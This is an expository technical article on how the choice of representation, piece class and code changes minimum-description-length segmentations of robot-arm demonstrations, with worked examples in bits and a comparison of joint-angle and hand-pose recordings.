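# How the choice of representation changes minimum-description-length task decompositions

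## Segmenting demonstrations by description length

Segmentation by description length divides a recorded task into subtasks when nobody has marked where the subtasks begin and end. For each candidate division, one counts the bits needed to write down the recording using that division, then keeps the division that needs the fewest. The method applies the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards. MDL treats learning as compression. Any regularity in data allows a shorter description of it, so the best hypothesis is the one that gives the shortest description overall.

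Machine learning researchers took up the idea as early as 1994. In *Finding Structure in Reinforcement Learning*, Thrun and Schwartz looked for skills, pieces of behaviour that are useful in more than one task. They counted the bytes needed to store a program's choices of action in four navigation tasks, and weighed the bytes saved by sharing choices between tasks against any loss in performance. They found two skills, which led to the two doors of a three-room grid. *CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) uses a current version of the method to divide 1,693 demonstrations on a simulated robot arm into short, reusable motions.

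The number of bits depends on how somebody chose to write the task down, however, and a different choice may favour a different division.

### A cup and a shelf

Suppose a person remotely controls a robot arm to move a cup from a table to a shelf. The demonstration is the resulting sequence of states (the positions of the arm and the cup) and actions (the motor commands), say 100 of each per second for ten seconds.

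A segmentation divides this sequence into consecutive pieces, each meant to be one subtask: reach for the cup, close the gripper, carry, open the gripper, withdraw. A task decomposition adds labels that show which pieces are instances of the same skill. Labeling the reach, the carry and the withdrawal all as "move the hand" gives three skills for five pieces. Carrying could also be a separate skill, because a full cup has to stay upright. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) likewise defines the problem as dividing a sequence into contiguous segments and assigning each segment one of at most K labels, with no labels or boundaries given beforehand.

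It is not obvious when to stop dividing a task into subtasks. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris, 2020) describes cleaning a house as cleaning the dishes, vacuuming and taking out the trash. Cleaning the dishes includes grasping a plate, and a grasp itself has phases. Description length is attractive partly because it offers a way to choose the level of division without asking a person.

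### What the bits pay for

The description length of a recording is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit it to a receiver. In the best code for a known set of probabilities, an outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A coin toss takes one bit, and one of eight equally likely outcomes takes three. Li, Lund and Hewaarachchi (2015), in *Multiple Changepoint Detection with Partial Information on Changepoint Times*, explain how this applies to measured quantities. If each number is rounded to a cell of width δ, it takes −log₂(f(x)δ) bits, where f is the probability density. Halving δ adds one bit per number.

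The sender can save bits by transmitting a list of skills first and then the demonstrations in terms of that list. This is a two-part code, and its total length is

$$L(\text{skills}) + L(\text{demonstrations} \mid \text{skills}).$$

In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald gives the general form, with any hypothesis in place of the skills. He points out that once a hypothesis assigns probabilities, the only reasonable length for the data is −log₂ P(data | hypothesis). But the length of the hypothesis depends on the code used to describe it, and can be very large under one code and quite short under another.

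In the cup task, bits are needed to encode four things, one of which is the position of each boundary. Under the count used in *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024), each position takes about log₂ n bits in a recording of n steps, or about 10 bits for 1,000 steps.

Naming one of N equally likely skills takes log₂ N bits. BEHAVIOR is a Stanford benchmark of simulated household tasks. According to its *Dataset* page, the 2025 release has 31 skill names, such as "pick up from" and "place on", and an average of 27 skills in a demonstration of 6.6 minutes. At just under 5 bits each, the names take about 134 bits per demonstration. If one skill made up half of all the pieces, a better code would use one bit to name it.

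The description length of a stored skill is the number of bits needed to specify it. For demonstrations recorded as strings of symbols, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL*, use ℓ log₂ K + log₂ L bits for a phrase of ℓ symbols, where K is the alphabet size and L is the maximum phrase length. For measured movements, a skill is a curve, and each coefficient fitted to N observations usually takes ½ log₂ N bits, which is 4 bits per coefficient for a segment of 256 steps.

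The remaining bits go to error, the difference between the skill's standard movement and the movement on record.

Arora and colleagues add up most of these items for each piece. Each motion in their system has a coarse name and a refining name, each from a list of 32. The refining name takes 5 bits and the duration 7.5 bits (187 lengths are possible), while the coarse name takes fewer bits if it often follows the previous coarse name. Cutting a demonstration into more pieces lowers the error but adds these bits for every extra piece. Whether the procedure started from pieces of 16, 32 or 64 steps, it moved towards the same typical length, and it ended with a boundary within three steps of 87% of the moments when the gripper changed. No rule tied boundaries to the gripper, but the gripper command is one of the seven numbers in each recorded action, so leaving a jump in it inside a piece presumably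 adds a lot to the description length.

### The two degenerate decompositions

Maximising the likelihood of the recorded demonstrations, without considering description length, is not enough to determine which skills to choose. *Learning Options via Compression* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the skill-learning method LOVE, explains why with two examples. One decomposition stores each whole demonstration as a single skill. Another makes every time step its own skill, which just gives back the original actions. Both reproduce the demonstrations perfectly, so no other decomposition can have a higher likelihood, but neither is much use for a new task.

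A small calculation with Xu and colleagues' code shows how these extremes affect its two parts. Suppose the alphabet has eight elementary motions, which take 3 bits each, and phrases are at most 16 symbols long, so stating a length takes 4 bits. There are two ways to fetch a cup (from the table or from the cupboard) and two ways to put it away (on the shelf or in the sink). Each way takes eight steps, and no shorter run of steps repeats often enough to be worth storing. The recordings cover all four combinations equally often. The eight single motions always stay in the dictionary, where they take up 56 bits.

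| Skills in the dictionary | Bits to store them | Bits per demonstration | Total, 4 demonstrations | Total, 28 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps only | 56 | 48 | 248 | 1,400 |
| Plus four whole demonstrations | 264 | 3.6 | 278 | 364 |
| Plus two fetches and two puts | 168 | 7.2 | 197 | 369 |

Storing single steps takes few bits, but the sender has to name sixteen of them for every demonstration. If the segments are whole demonstrations, the sender names only one each time but has to spell out each fetch and each put twice, because each occurs in two of the four combinations. With four demonstrations, dividing them into fetching and putting saves 51 bits over the better of these two alternatives.

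Splitting the demonstrations into halves gives the shortest description only when there are neither too few recordings nor too many. If the only recording is the cup going from table to shelf, nothing repeats, so storing a phrase takes more bits than it saves. The description takes 104 bits as single steps, 111 as one phrase, and 119 as two halves. With 28 recordings, storing whole demonstrations gives a slightly shorter description than storing halves, because the longer phrases are used often enough to save more bits than the extra ones needed to store them.

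Researchers often leave out the storage term. Jiang and colleagues minimise only the second part of the code, arguing that nobody has a good way to measure the length of a neural network in bits. Arora and colleagues also leave the storage of their list of motions out of the sum they minimise. The main things discouraging one skill per demonstration are then the limited number of skills and the limited capacity of the network, which may not be enough. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference*, report that on harder, longer tasks a learner with the compression objective of Jiang and colleagues may still mark an entire trajectory as one skill. They attribute this to the huge number of possible segmentations, which makes it easy for the search to get stuck. Omitting the storage term would also make this outcome more likely.

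### The same moment in four languages

The toy calculation started from a string of symbols, but a robot arm's recordings don't come in that form. The example below describes the cup task in four possible languages at two moments, just after the cup has left the table and half a second later. The figures are invented but consistent with each other.

| Language | Cup just off the table | Half a second later |
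|---|---|---|
| Joint angles (degrees) | 12, 48, −5, 91, 20, 37, 4 | 19, 61, −3, 74, 22, 40, 6 |
| Hand pose (metres) | hand at (0.52, −0.10, 0.84), palm level, gripper closed | hand at (0.52, −0.02, 1.02), palm level, gripper closed |
| Object states (metres) | cup at (0.52, −0.10, 0.78), upright | cup at (0.52, −0.02, 0.96), upright |
| Predicates | Held(cup) true, On(cup, table) false, On(cup, shelf) false | the same |

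A predicate is a statement about the world that is true or false at each moment, such as Kroemer and colleagues' example, On(Cup, Table). They divide a task's state into the state of the robot and the states of the objects around it, and the same division separates the upper two rows from the lower two. Changing the description language doesn't require running the task again, because BEHAVIOR supplies the robot's own body readings, the true object states and skill annotations for one set of demonstrations. BEHAVIOR's 2026 edition also expresses its task goals as symbolic conditions.

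"Representation" often refers to three separate choices. Here it means only the variables, alphabet and precision of the recording, such as seven joint angles recorded to the nearest degree.

The piece class is the set of shapes that a single segment may take. Suppose the arm carries the cup 40 cm at a steady speed, and the recording gives its position to the nearest centimetre. If pieces may be straight lines at constant speed, the carry is one piece. If pieces have to be constant levels, the same recording takes about forty, or fewer if a larger error is allowed. A richer class takes more bits to specify. In *Inference for Multiple Change-points in Piecewise Locally Stationary Time Series* (2026), for example, segments may follow polynomials of different degrees, so the sender has to transmit each segment's degree as well as its coefficients.

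Finally, the result depends on the code that assigns the bits. Whole demonstrations came out ahead at 28 recordings because Xu and colleagues give every name in the dictionary the same length, here log₂ 12 or about 3.6 bits, so two names take twice as many bits as one. If the sender and receiver instead agree beforehand that a fetch comes first and a put second, with two equally likely versions of each, then each takes one bit and a demonstration takes two. Naming one of four equally likely whole demonstrations also takes two bits, so the fetch-and-put dictionary keeps its 96-bit advantage in storage, however many recordings there are.

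Li and colleagues show that encoding a coefficient takes ½ log₂ N − log₂ c bits, where c is a constant that most users never look at and reflects how finely the sender chose to round the coefficient. For 100 observations, c = 4 gives 1.3 bits and c = ¼ gives 5.3. That difference can reverse the ranking of two segmentations with different numbers of coefficients, though it matters less as N grows. Part of the problem is the use of two-part codes, which *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls generally suboptimal among universal codes (codes that do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in a class, whichever that turns out to be). Li and colleagues avoid the constant for the levels between breaks by averaging over all their possible values, but they must then choose a prior probability for each value.

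A description language consists of a representation, a piece class and a code. The three are easy to confuse because changing the representation's variables tends to change which movements the piece class covers, even when its name stays the same. For example, "a straight line at constant speed" describes one set of movements when the variables are joint angles and another when they are hand positions.

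### Shortest and intended

The intended decomposition is the set of subtasks the demonstrator was pursuing. The definition of description length does not refer to these subtasks, so the shortest decomposition can differ from the intended one. If the demonstrator stops halfway to look for a free spot on the shelf, the shortest decomposition may well treat the pause as a separate segment, although it was not a subtask. It may also have no boundary between two intended subtasks, such as lifting an object clear and then bringing it over, if the demonstrator does both in one smooth curve. Grünwald states explicitly that MDL does not assume that any of its candidate hypotheses is true. He defends the preference for short descriptions as a good strategy when there is little data, and he denies that it amounts to a belief that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

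Researchers usually score a segmentation against labels that people have added, which don't directly record intentions either. In *FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of two-armed manipulation, a separate team drew the subtask boundaries to avoid labelling bias from the people who had operated the robot. The median subtask lasts 8.6 seconds, against 3.5 seconds in a comparable dataset where the arms move at similar speeds.

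Suppose two engineers record the same cup task, one in joint angles and the other in predicates, and each finds the shortest decomposition under a sensible piece class and code. Their boundaries and labels can be compared, but their bit totals cannot, because seven finely measured angles take more bits than three truth values whatever the person did. The invariance theorem bounds the difference between shortest program lengths in any two general-purpose programming languages by a constant, but it does not guarantee that the two decompositions will agree on a handful of short recordings. The open questions are whether they agree and, where they differ, whether either one matches the subtasks that the person steering the arm had in mind.

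## Which changes of representation can change the shortest segmentation

A change of representation leaves the shortest segmentation the same if a smooth, one-to-one formula converts one recording into the other and every hypothesis goes through the same conversion. The description length of every segmentation then shifts by the same number of bits. The ranking can change if the set of allowed shapes does not go through the conversion, if the conversion discards information, if the new numbers are rounded afresh, or if the number of bits assigned to skills or boundaries changes.

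### When the ranking stays the same

Let x_t be the numbers in the first recording at step t, and let y_t = f(x_t) be the numbers in the second. A hypothesis H consists of a segmentation, a movement for each piece, and a probability distribution for the errors. H assigns the whole first recording a probability density p_H(x₁, …, x_n).

The conversion f stretches or squeezes space. A small box of volume V around x_t turns into a region of volume |det Df(x_t)| V, where Df is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. Carrying the hypothesis over means that this region keeps the probability that the box had. Density is probability divided by volume, so the density in the new language is

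$$q_H(y_1,\dots,y_n) = \frac{p_H(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{\prod_t |\det Df(x_t)|}.$$

Taking −log₂ of both sides gives the description lengths:

$$-\log_2 q_H(y_1,\dots,y_n) = -\log_2 p_H(x_1,\dots,x_n) + \sum_t \log_2 |\det Df(x_t)|.$$

H does not appear in the last term. If a cut at step 400 saves 12 bits in the first language, it also saves 12 bits in the second, as long as boundaries and skills take the same number of bits in both.

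Converting centimetres to inches, for example, multiplies each distance by 0.3937, and log₂ 0.3937 is −1.345. At a precision of one unit, the description of a recording of 1,000 distances therefore gets 1,345 bits shorter, however the recording is divided. If the second engineer instead records the base-2 logarithm of each distance, the description gets 2.8 bits shorter for a reading of 10 cm and 6.1 bits shorter for a reading of 100 cm. The reduction depends on the reading, but the total over the recording is the same for every segmentation.

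Grünwald relies on the same cancellation when he fits curves to points. He ignores the bits that encode the points' horizontal positions because their number is the same for every curve.

### A straight line that is no longer the same line

In practice, people rarely translate the piece class into the new variables. Instead, they apply the same description, such as "straight line at constant speed", to those variables.

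Suppose a hand moves away from the cup, slowly at first and then at a steady 80 cm per second, and a sensor records the distance between them five times a second. Each piece must be a straight line that fits the recorded distances exactly. Every piece takes the same number of bits, so the shortest segmentation has the fewest pieces.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
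| Distance (cm) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 | 80 | 96 |
| log₂ of distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5.58 | 6 | 6.32 | 6.58 |
| Piece, using lines in centimetres | A | A | B | B | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Piece, using lines in logarithms | A | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | C | C |

Both languages need at least three pieces, and each allows only one segmentation with three, but the two segmentations have no boundary in common. The conversion lost no information, since anyone can recover the distances from the logarithms. To get the first segmentation from the logarithms, the second engineer would have to allow pieces of the form log₂(a + bt), because straight lines in centimetres take that form when converted.

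Few engineers would do this, because they usually change the representation to get a convenient set of simple shapes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), a survey of how robots learn from demonstrations, leaves the choice of representation to the designer. Its list of questions to answer when building a system includes how to record the expert, which features to imitate, and whether to represent behaviour by symbols, trajectories, or states and actions.

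Changes of unit, shifts of the origin, rotations, and any combination of these preserve straight lines at constant speed. But a hypothesis also includes a distribution of errors, so even a change of unit can change the shortest segmentation. Suppose the code assumes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one unit, whatever the variable. An error of e units then takes e²/2 × 1.44 bits more than no error. If leaving a small turn of the wrist inside a longer piece puts ten readings off by 5 degrees each, the errors take 180 extra bits. Each extra piece takes 30 bits, so cutting there shortens the description. In radians, the same errors are 0.087 units each and take a twentieth of a bit altogether, so the cut disappears. Converting the standard deviation along with the angle, or estimating it separately for each variable, avoids this problem.

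### Discarded variables

A change of representation can't be reversed if it gives several states of the world the same reading. Suppose the hand hovers over the table for ten steps, then moves sideways at 3 cm per step for another ten without changing height. If we record position and height, fitting a single straight line leaves errors that take about 270 bits to encode, assuming a standard deviation of 1 cm. A second piece takes only 30 bits and removes those errors, so the shortest segmentation has two pieces. If we record only height, the recording is flat for all twenty steps. A second piece would add 30 bits without reducing any error, so the shortest segmentation has one piece.

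The derivation above breaks down here because the difference between the two description lengths now depends on the hypothesis. If y leaves out part of x, then for each hypothesis

$$L_H(x) = L_H(y) + L_H(x \mid y),$$

where the last term is the number of bits needed to fill in what y left out. For the hovering hand, that term is about 270 bits larger without the cut than with it, and the height recording omits it entirely.

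Discarding a variable doesn't change the shortest segmentation if encoding that variable would take the same number of bits under every segmentation. This is probably true of the cup's colour. But the engineer has to know in advance which variables don't affect the boundaries.

### New rounding

The derivation also assumed fine rounding. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy (2006) point out in *Bayes not Bust!* that people always record data to finite accuracy. Calculating the number of bits in a rounded reading from its probability density and the width of the rounding step is accurate only if the step is narrow compared with the spread of the errors.

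Suppose one engineer rounds distances to the nearest centimetre, and the other rounds their logarithms so that each step is 10% larger than the last. The second engineer's steps are 1 cm wide at 10 cm and 10 cm wide at 100 cm. The demonstrator twice shifts the hand by 4 cm for ten readings, once from 10 cm to 14 cm and once from 100 cm to 104 cm.

In centimetres, leaving either shift inside the surrounding piece takes over 100 bits, while cutting it out takes two boundaries, or about 60 bits, so both shifts become segments. On the logarithmic scale, the near shift covers about three and a half steps and still becomes a segment. The far shift covers only 0.4 of a step, so all of its readings can round to the same value as their neighbours, and in that case no choice of piece class can recover it.

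### New prices

A conversion may change the number of bits assigned to each skill or boundary even if it keeps the shapes, errors and precision the same. Rotating the table's axes by 45 degrees isolates this effect, because rotation preserves distances, keeps constant-speed lines straight and at constant speed, and doesn't change errors that are equally large in every direction.

Suppose the code saves bits on velocities of zero. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) describes a natural code for specifying which k of m coefficients are nonzero. It takes log₂(m + 1) bits for k and log₂(m choose k) bits for the positions. With three velocities, that comes to 3.6 bits if one or two are nonzero. If each nonzero velocity takes another 4 bits, a horizontal movement along one axis takes 7.6 bits and a diagonal one takes 11.6.

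If the hand moves diagonally across the table and slows down halfway, in a recording of 512 steps, a boundary takes 9 bits. Including that boundary, an additional piece takes 20.6 bits with the original axes, but only 16.6 with the rotated axes, because the movement runs along one of them. If cutting at the change of speed saves 18 bits of error, the shortest description has two pieces with the rotated axes and one with the original axes.

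According to Dowe and colleagues, choosing a code for hypotheses implicitly assigns each one a prior probability of 2 to the power of minus its code length in bits. If a code describes a movement along an axis in 4 fewer bits than a diagonal one, it implies that the movement along the axis is 16 times as probable. Rotating the axes but keeping the code changes which movements get that advantage. Changing the alphabet can similarly change the code lengths in a skill dictionary.

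### When bit totals are comparable

An engineer who wants to recover the old segmentation can carry over the shapes, the error distribution, the code lengths and the original rounding steps. If these are not carried over, choosing the representation with the shorter total description is valid only when both descriptions reproduce the same data to the same precision.

In the cup task, a log of the three predicates takes about 50 bits. Over ten seconds at 100 steps per second, the predicates change four times: the cup leaves the table, the hand grasps it, the hand lets go, and the cup reaches the shelf. Each change takes 10 bits for its time and 1.6 bits for the choice of predicate, and the starting values take three bits in total.

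Seven joint angles over the same period make 7,000 readings. If the errors have a standard deviation of one rounding step, each reading takes about 2 bits, for a total of about 14,000 bits. The predicate log is nearly 300 times shorter, partly because it omits details needed to reconstruct the motion, such as the speed of the reach and the height of its path. The joint angles, in turn, don't determine where the cup is. For a fair comparison, each engineer would have to add the bits needed to recover whatever the other one recorded.

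Precision matters just as much. Recording the angles to a tenth of a degree instead of a whole degree adds about 3.3 bits per reading once the rounding steps are fine enough, or 23,000 bits in total. No plausible choice of boundaries changes the description length by that much.

For smooth, one-to-one conversions, one can compare the two totals directly after subtracting the sum of log₂ |det Df(x_t)| from the second and allowing for any difference in rounding. A shorter description then means that the pieces of that language and their code lengths suit the recording better. Both engineers must have fixed their languages before seeing the recording, or else add the bits needed to name the one they chose, because, as Grünwald points out, anyone who has seen the data can design a code that writes it as the single digit 1.

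### What refined MDL settles

The code lengths in the rotation example were arbitrary. A version of MDL that Grünwald calls "refined", in contrast to "crude" two-part codes, removes much of this arbitrariness. It assigns one code to the whole class of movements instead of describing a movement's coefficients and then the data.

The code comes from a distribution called normalised maximum likelihood (NML). For every recording x that could have occurred, find the coefficients θ̂(x) that fit it best, and note the probability they give it. These probabilities add up to more than one, so divide each of them by their sum. The description length is then

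$$-\log_2 P(x \mid \hat\theta(x)) + \log_2 \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid \hat\theta(x')).$$

The first term measures fit. The second, the complexity of the class, is larger the more recordings the class can fit well.

Suppose a demonstrator picks up two cups, each with the left hand (L) or the right (R), and the class contains every possible bias towards one hand. The best-fitting bias for each sequence gives LL and RR a probability of 1 each, and LR and RL a probability of ¼ each. These probabilities sum to 2.5, so the complexity is log₂ 2.5, or about 1.32 bits. The table compares NML with a pair of two-part codes, which first specify a bias of 0, ½ or 1.

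| Recording | Two-part code, equal prices | Two-part code, ½ cheaper | NML |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL or RR | 1.58 bits | 2 bits | 1.32 bits |
| LR or RL | 3.58 bits | 3 bits | 3.32 bits |

On every recording, NML uses 1.32 bits more than a code based on the bias that best fits that recording, chosen in hindsight. No other code has a smaller worst-case excess, because the probabilities must add up to one, so shortening the code for one recording lengthens the code for another. The engineer therefore has no code lengths to set within the class.

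The choice of parameters for the model doesn't matter either. The best fit to a recording is equally good whether a line is described by its slope or its angle, so the NML length is the same. Converting the data also leaves the complexity unchanged if the model class is converted too, because the densities fall by the same factor as the volumes grow.

Classes with the same number of coefficients can also differ in complexity. Grünwald describes an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt with two laws of perception, Stevens' y = axᵇ and Fechner's y = a ln(x + b), which both have two coefficients. They generated samples of four points from Fechner's law, and Stevens' law fitted 67% of the samples better than Fechner's law did. Refined MDL corrects for the greater flexibility of Stevens' law. Pieces in a segmentation are often short, so without this correction a class could be chosen for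 them just because it is flexible.

Under this method, a constant level with normally distributed errors, one of the simplest piece classes, has infinite complexity if the level can be any number. If the level must lie in an interval of width w, the complexity is log₂(w√n / (σ√(2π))) bits for n readings with standard deviation σ. For 100 readings, σ = 1 cm and w = 100 cm, that is 8.6 bits. Doubling w adds one bit to every piece, so the engineer's estimate of how far the arm can reach can change the number of pieces in the shortest segmentation.

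Grünwald and Roos replace the fixed range with a "luckiness function", a weighting that determines which data the code will do well on when samples are small. They acknowledge that this function is often partly subjective. As a default, they suggest using the first few readings to set the weighting and comparing models on the rest. This seems hard to apply to segmentation, because each piece has its own level, and readings from the start of the recording give no information about the level of a piece that begins halfway through.

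Refined MDL also leaves open which classes to compare. *Description length of canonical and microcanonical models* (2023) describes the principle as selecting from a "basket of competing models", which someone must choose beforehand. Grünwald gives an example with binary sequences in which each symbol may depend on the one before. This class has two coefficients. The usual simpler class has one coefficient and treats the symbols as independent tosses of a biased coin. Another one-coefficient class gives the same probability of repeating the previous symbol whether it was a zero or a one. A long sequence that strictly alternates takes about one bit per symbol in the coin-toss class and almost no bits per symbol in the other one-coefficient class.

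Movements at constant joint speed and movements at constant hand speed are likewise two small classes within the much larger class of smooth movements. NML treats all members of each class alike, but it gives no reason to start with one class rather than the other. Grünwald replies that every method for choosing between models has this problem, and that the only alternative is to treat all hypotheses in the large class equally, which leads to extreme overfitting. A single demonstration with five pieces is a very small sample, and he concedes that different ways of dividing the large class may be equally justified and lead to different conclusions on small samples.

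## Joint angles against hand poses

Joint angles and hand poses are the two usual ways of recording a robot arm's motion. Converting hand positions into joint angles bends straight lines, unlike rotating the table's axes. To move the hand in a straight line, the joints usually have to speed up, slow down or reverse. A two-link arm is enough to show how this changes the shortest segmentation.

### A stroke and an arc

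Suppose the arm moves in a plane, with its shoulder at the origin and two links of length 1. The shoulder angle θ₁ gives the direction of the first link. The elbow angle θ₂ is how far the second link turns away from the first, so it is zero when the arm is straight. The hand is at

$$x = \cos\theta_1 + \cos(\theta_1+\theta_2), \qquad y = \sin\theta_1 + \sin(\theta_1+\theta_2).$$

Its distance r from the shoulder depends only on the elbow, because r² = 2 + 2 cos θ₂.

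The demonstrator makes two movements of two seconds each. The first moves the hand in a straight line from (−1, 1) to (1, 1) at constant speed. In the second, the elbow stays at 90 degrees while the shoulder turns at constant speed, which carries the hand back along an arc of radius √2.

| Time (s) | Hand x | Hand y | Shoulder (°) | Elbow (°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 60.6 | 112 |
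| 1 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 120 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 7.4 | 112 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| 2.5 | 0.54 | 1.31 | 22.5 | 90 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.41 | 45 | 90 |
| 3.5 | −0.54 | 1.31 | 67.5 | 90 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 90 | 90 |

During the stroke, the hand moves closer to the shoulder until directly above it, then moves away. The elbow therefore bends to 120 degrees by the halfway point and then straightens, although the hand never changes speed or direction.

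In either language, a piece joins two readings, and both coordinates change at a constant rate in between. In each coordinate, every reading must lie within 0.15 link lengths of the piece for the hand, or within 0.15 radians (about 8.6 degrees) for the joints. A piece takes 24 bits: 8 for each of its two end coordinates and 8 for its duration. Its start needs no bits because it is where the last piece ended. Every piece takes the same number of bits, so the shortest description has the fewest pieces.

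In hand coordinates, the stroke is exactly one piece. A single piece for the arc would miss its top by 0.414, but two pieces that meet at the top miss by at most 0.10. The meeting point can be anywhere between 39% and 61% of the way along the arc. The stroke and arc together take three pieces, or 72 bits.

In joint coordinates, one piece represents the arc exactly. A single piece for the stroke would keep the elbow at 90 degrees throughout and be off by 30 degrees. Two pieces that meet in the middle are off by at most 7.6 degrees, and the meeting point must be between 46% and 55% of the way along the stroke. The stroke's two pieces and the arc's one also total 72 bits.

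Both languages produce a boundary at or very near the turn, where the demonstrator changed movements. Each also produces one the demonstrator did not intend. The joint-angle language splits the stroke, because a single joint piece between the stroke's two ends would move the hand along the arc instead. The hand-pose language splits the arc, because a single hand piece between the arc's two ends would move the hand along the stroke. As with distances and their logarithms, the languages disagree because they apply "constant rate" to different variables. A code that allowed both kinds of piece could describe the recording with two pieces, but it would need extra bits to specify the kind of each.

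### How the tolerance changes the count

The next table gives the same count for other tolerances, ignoring the slight rounding of the end coordinates. The first number in each sum is for the stroke and the second is for the arc.

| Tolerance (link lengths or radians) | Hand pieces | Hand bits | Joint pieces | Joint bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 + 1 | 48 | 1 + 1 | 48 |
| 0.15 | 1 + 2 | 72 | 2 + 1 | 72 |
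| 0.10 | 1 + 2 | 72 | 3 + 1 | 96 |
| 0.05 | 1 + 3 | 96 | 4 + 1 | 120 |

At a tolerance of 0.60, both languages describe the motion in two pieces, but the tolerance is so loose that it hardly constrains where the boundary falls. In hand coordinates, the cut could come a third of a second before the turn. At 0.10, the hand description is 24 bits shorter than the joint description but still cuts the arc at the top, so an engineer who picked the language with the shorter total would not get the two movements.

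Equal numbers in the first column don't mean equal accuracy. When the hand is 1.41 link lengths from the shoulder, an error of 0.15 radians at the shoulder moves it by 0.21 link lengths. However, the tie at 0.15 remains when joint errors are measured by how far they displace the hand, because the two-piece version of the stroke keeps the hand within 0.125 link lengths of its true position in each coordinate.

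In robotics, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) apply almost the same rule in *Waypoint-Based Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They approximate a demonstration with the fewest straight segments that stay within an error limit, in either joint angles or hand poses. They expect demonstrators to depart from straight motion at important events, such as a grasp. In the two-link example, however, the coordinates determine whether the motion departs from a straight line.

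Shi and colleagues suggest choosing the budget for a new task so that there is about one piece end for every eight recorded steps, though anything from one in five to one in fifteen usually works. A typical demonstration in their two-armed simulation lasts 400 to 500 steps, so this would give 50 to 60 pieces. They chose this range because it helps a robot learn, and success on a real coffee-making task did rise from 36% to 64%. But choosing the budget this way largely fixes the number of pieces in advance, however many subtasks the demonstrator had in mind.

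### What existing segmenters would do with the example

*CoBT* (2024), a system that builds robot programs from one demonstration, looks for changes in hand speed. In the example, the hand moves out at 1 link length per second and back at 1.11, so its speed changes only at the turn, and a sensitive enough detector would find exactly the two movements. If the hand also returned at 1 link length per second, its speed would not change unless it paused.

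*Can Co-robots Learn to Teach?* (2016) instead assigns each joint one of three motion states based on its velocity, partly because such segments are easy to explain to a person holding a joystick. If the three states are forwards, backwards and still, a new segment starts when the elbow reverses in mid-stroke, whatever the tolerance.

A different piece class can remove the unwanted cut in the arc without leaving hand space. *Learning Forward & Reverse Skills from a Single Unfinished Demonstration* (2026) tracks the hand's twist, which combines its sliding and turning, and cuts where the twist changes direction. A steady turn about a fixed axis and a straight slide both have a constant twist. If a wrist kept the hand level during the stroke and stayed locked during the return, each movement would be one piece. On 20 demonstrations of four constrained tasks, including turning a screw, the method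 scored 0.92 out of 1 for placing boundaries within half a second of the reference. These tasks suit the method because the object forces the hand to slide or turn.

### The same human movements in both spaces

Sternad and Schaal (1999), in *Segmentation of endpoint trajectories does not imply segmented control*, compared hand paths and joint angles from the same recordings. People drew ellipses and figures of eight in the air with the whole arm while the experimenters recorded the hand's path and seven joint angles. Earlier researchers had concluded from hand paths that such drawing consists of separate strokes, partly because the relation between the hand's speed and the curvature of its path seemed to jump from stroke to stroke, and partly because the path seemed to consist of flat pieces lying in different planes.

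Sternad and Schaal found the same signs of segmentation in hand paths, but the joint angles oscillated smoothly, with no obvious segments. They then fitted sine waves to the joint angles and ran them on a robot arm with seven joints. The robot's hand path showed the same apparent segments, although its commands were not divided into segments. They traced the segments to the nonlinear conversion from joint angles to hand positions.

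This is the closest real counterpart to the two-link example, though the experiment did not count bits. It shows that a boundary in hand space need not correspond to anything in the control of the arm, but not that joint angles are the right representation in general. The contrast also depends on the class of pieces. If each piece must change at a constant rate, a sine wave needs at least one boundary per swing, so the joint recording would have many boundaries too.

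Natural reaches can be curved in both joint space and hand space. *Energy Constraints Determine the Selection of Reaching Movement Trajectories in Macaque Monkeys* plots 19 short reaches both as hand paths and as shoulder and elbow angles. The reaches deviate from a straight line in both spaces, by amounts that vary between reaches. A single reach may therefore need several pieces in both representations if the tolerance is tight.

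### Several postures for one hand position

The two-link arm can also reach (−1, 1) with the elbow bent the other way, with the shoulder at 180 degrees and the elbow at −90. If the demonstrator makes the same stroke in this mirrored posture, the shoulder goes from 180 through 150 to 90 degrees, and the elbow from −90 through −120 to −90. The hand recording does not change. A skill dictionary in hand coordinates therefore stores one stroke, at 24 bits, while one in joint coordinates stores two strokes of two pieces each, at 96 bits. The joint dictionary also labels the two performances as different skills.

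Many robot arms can hold the same hand pose in a continuous range of postures. A hand pose has six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, so an arm with seven joints has one more than it needs and can swing its elbow while the hand stays still. Roboticists call this kinematic redundancy. In *Pixel*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) use it in a household robot to reach hand targets while keeping the arms away from joint limits and the robot's own body. If the elbow moves while the hand stays still, a joint recording may gain a segment that a hand recording cannot contain.

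People also use this freedom, and how they use it depends on what they did before. Hansen, Grimme and colleagues (2018), in *Anticipatory coarticulation in non-speeded arm movements can be motor-equivalent*, asked participants to move an object to one target and then to a second, and analysed ten joint angles. They separated the joint differences that move the hand from those that don't, and found that the previous movement had a strong influence. In *Carry-over coarticulation in joint angles*, the first movement began at one of six positions and always ended at the same central target. The joint angles at that target depended on where the arm had started, and the differences lasted through the second movement.

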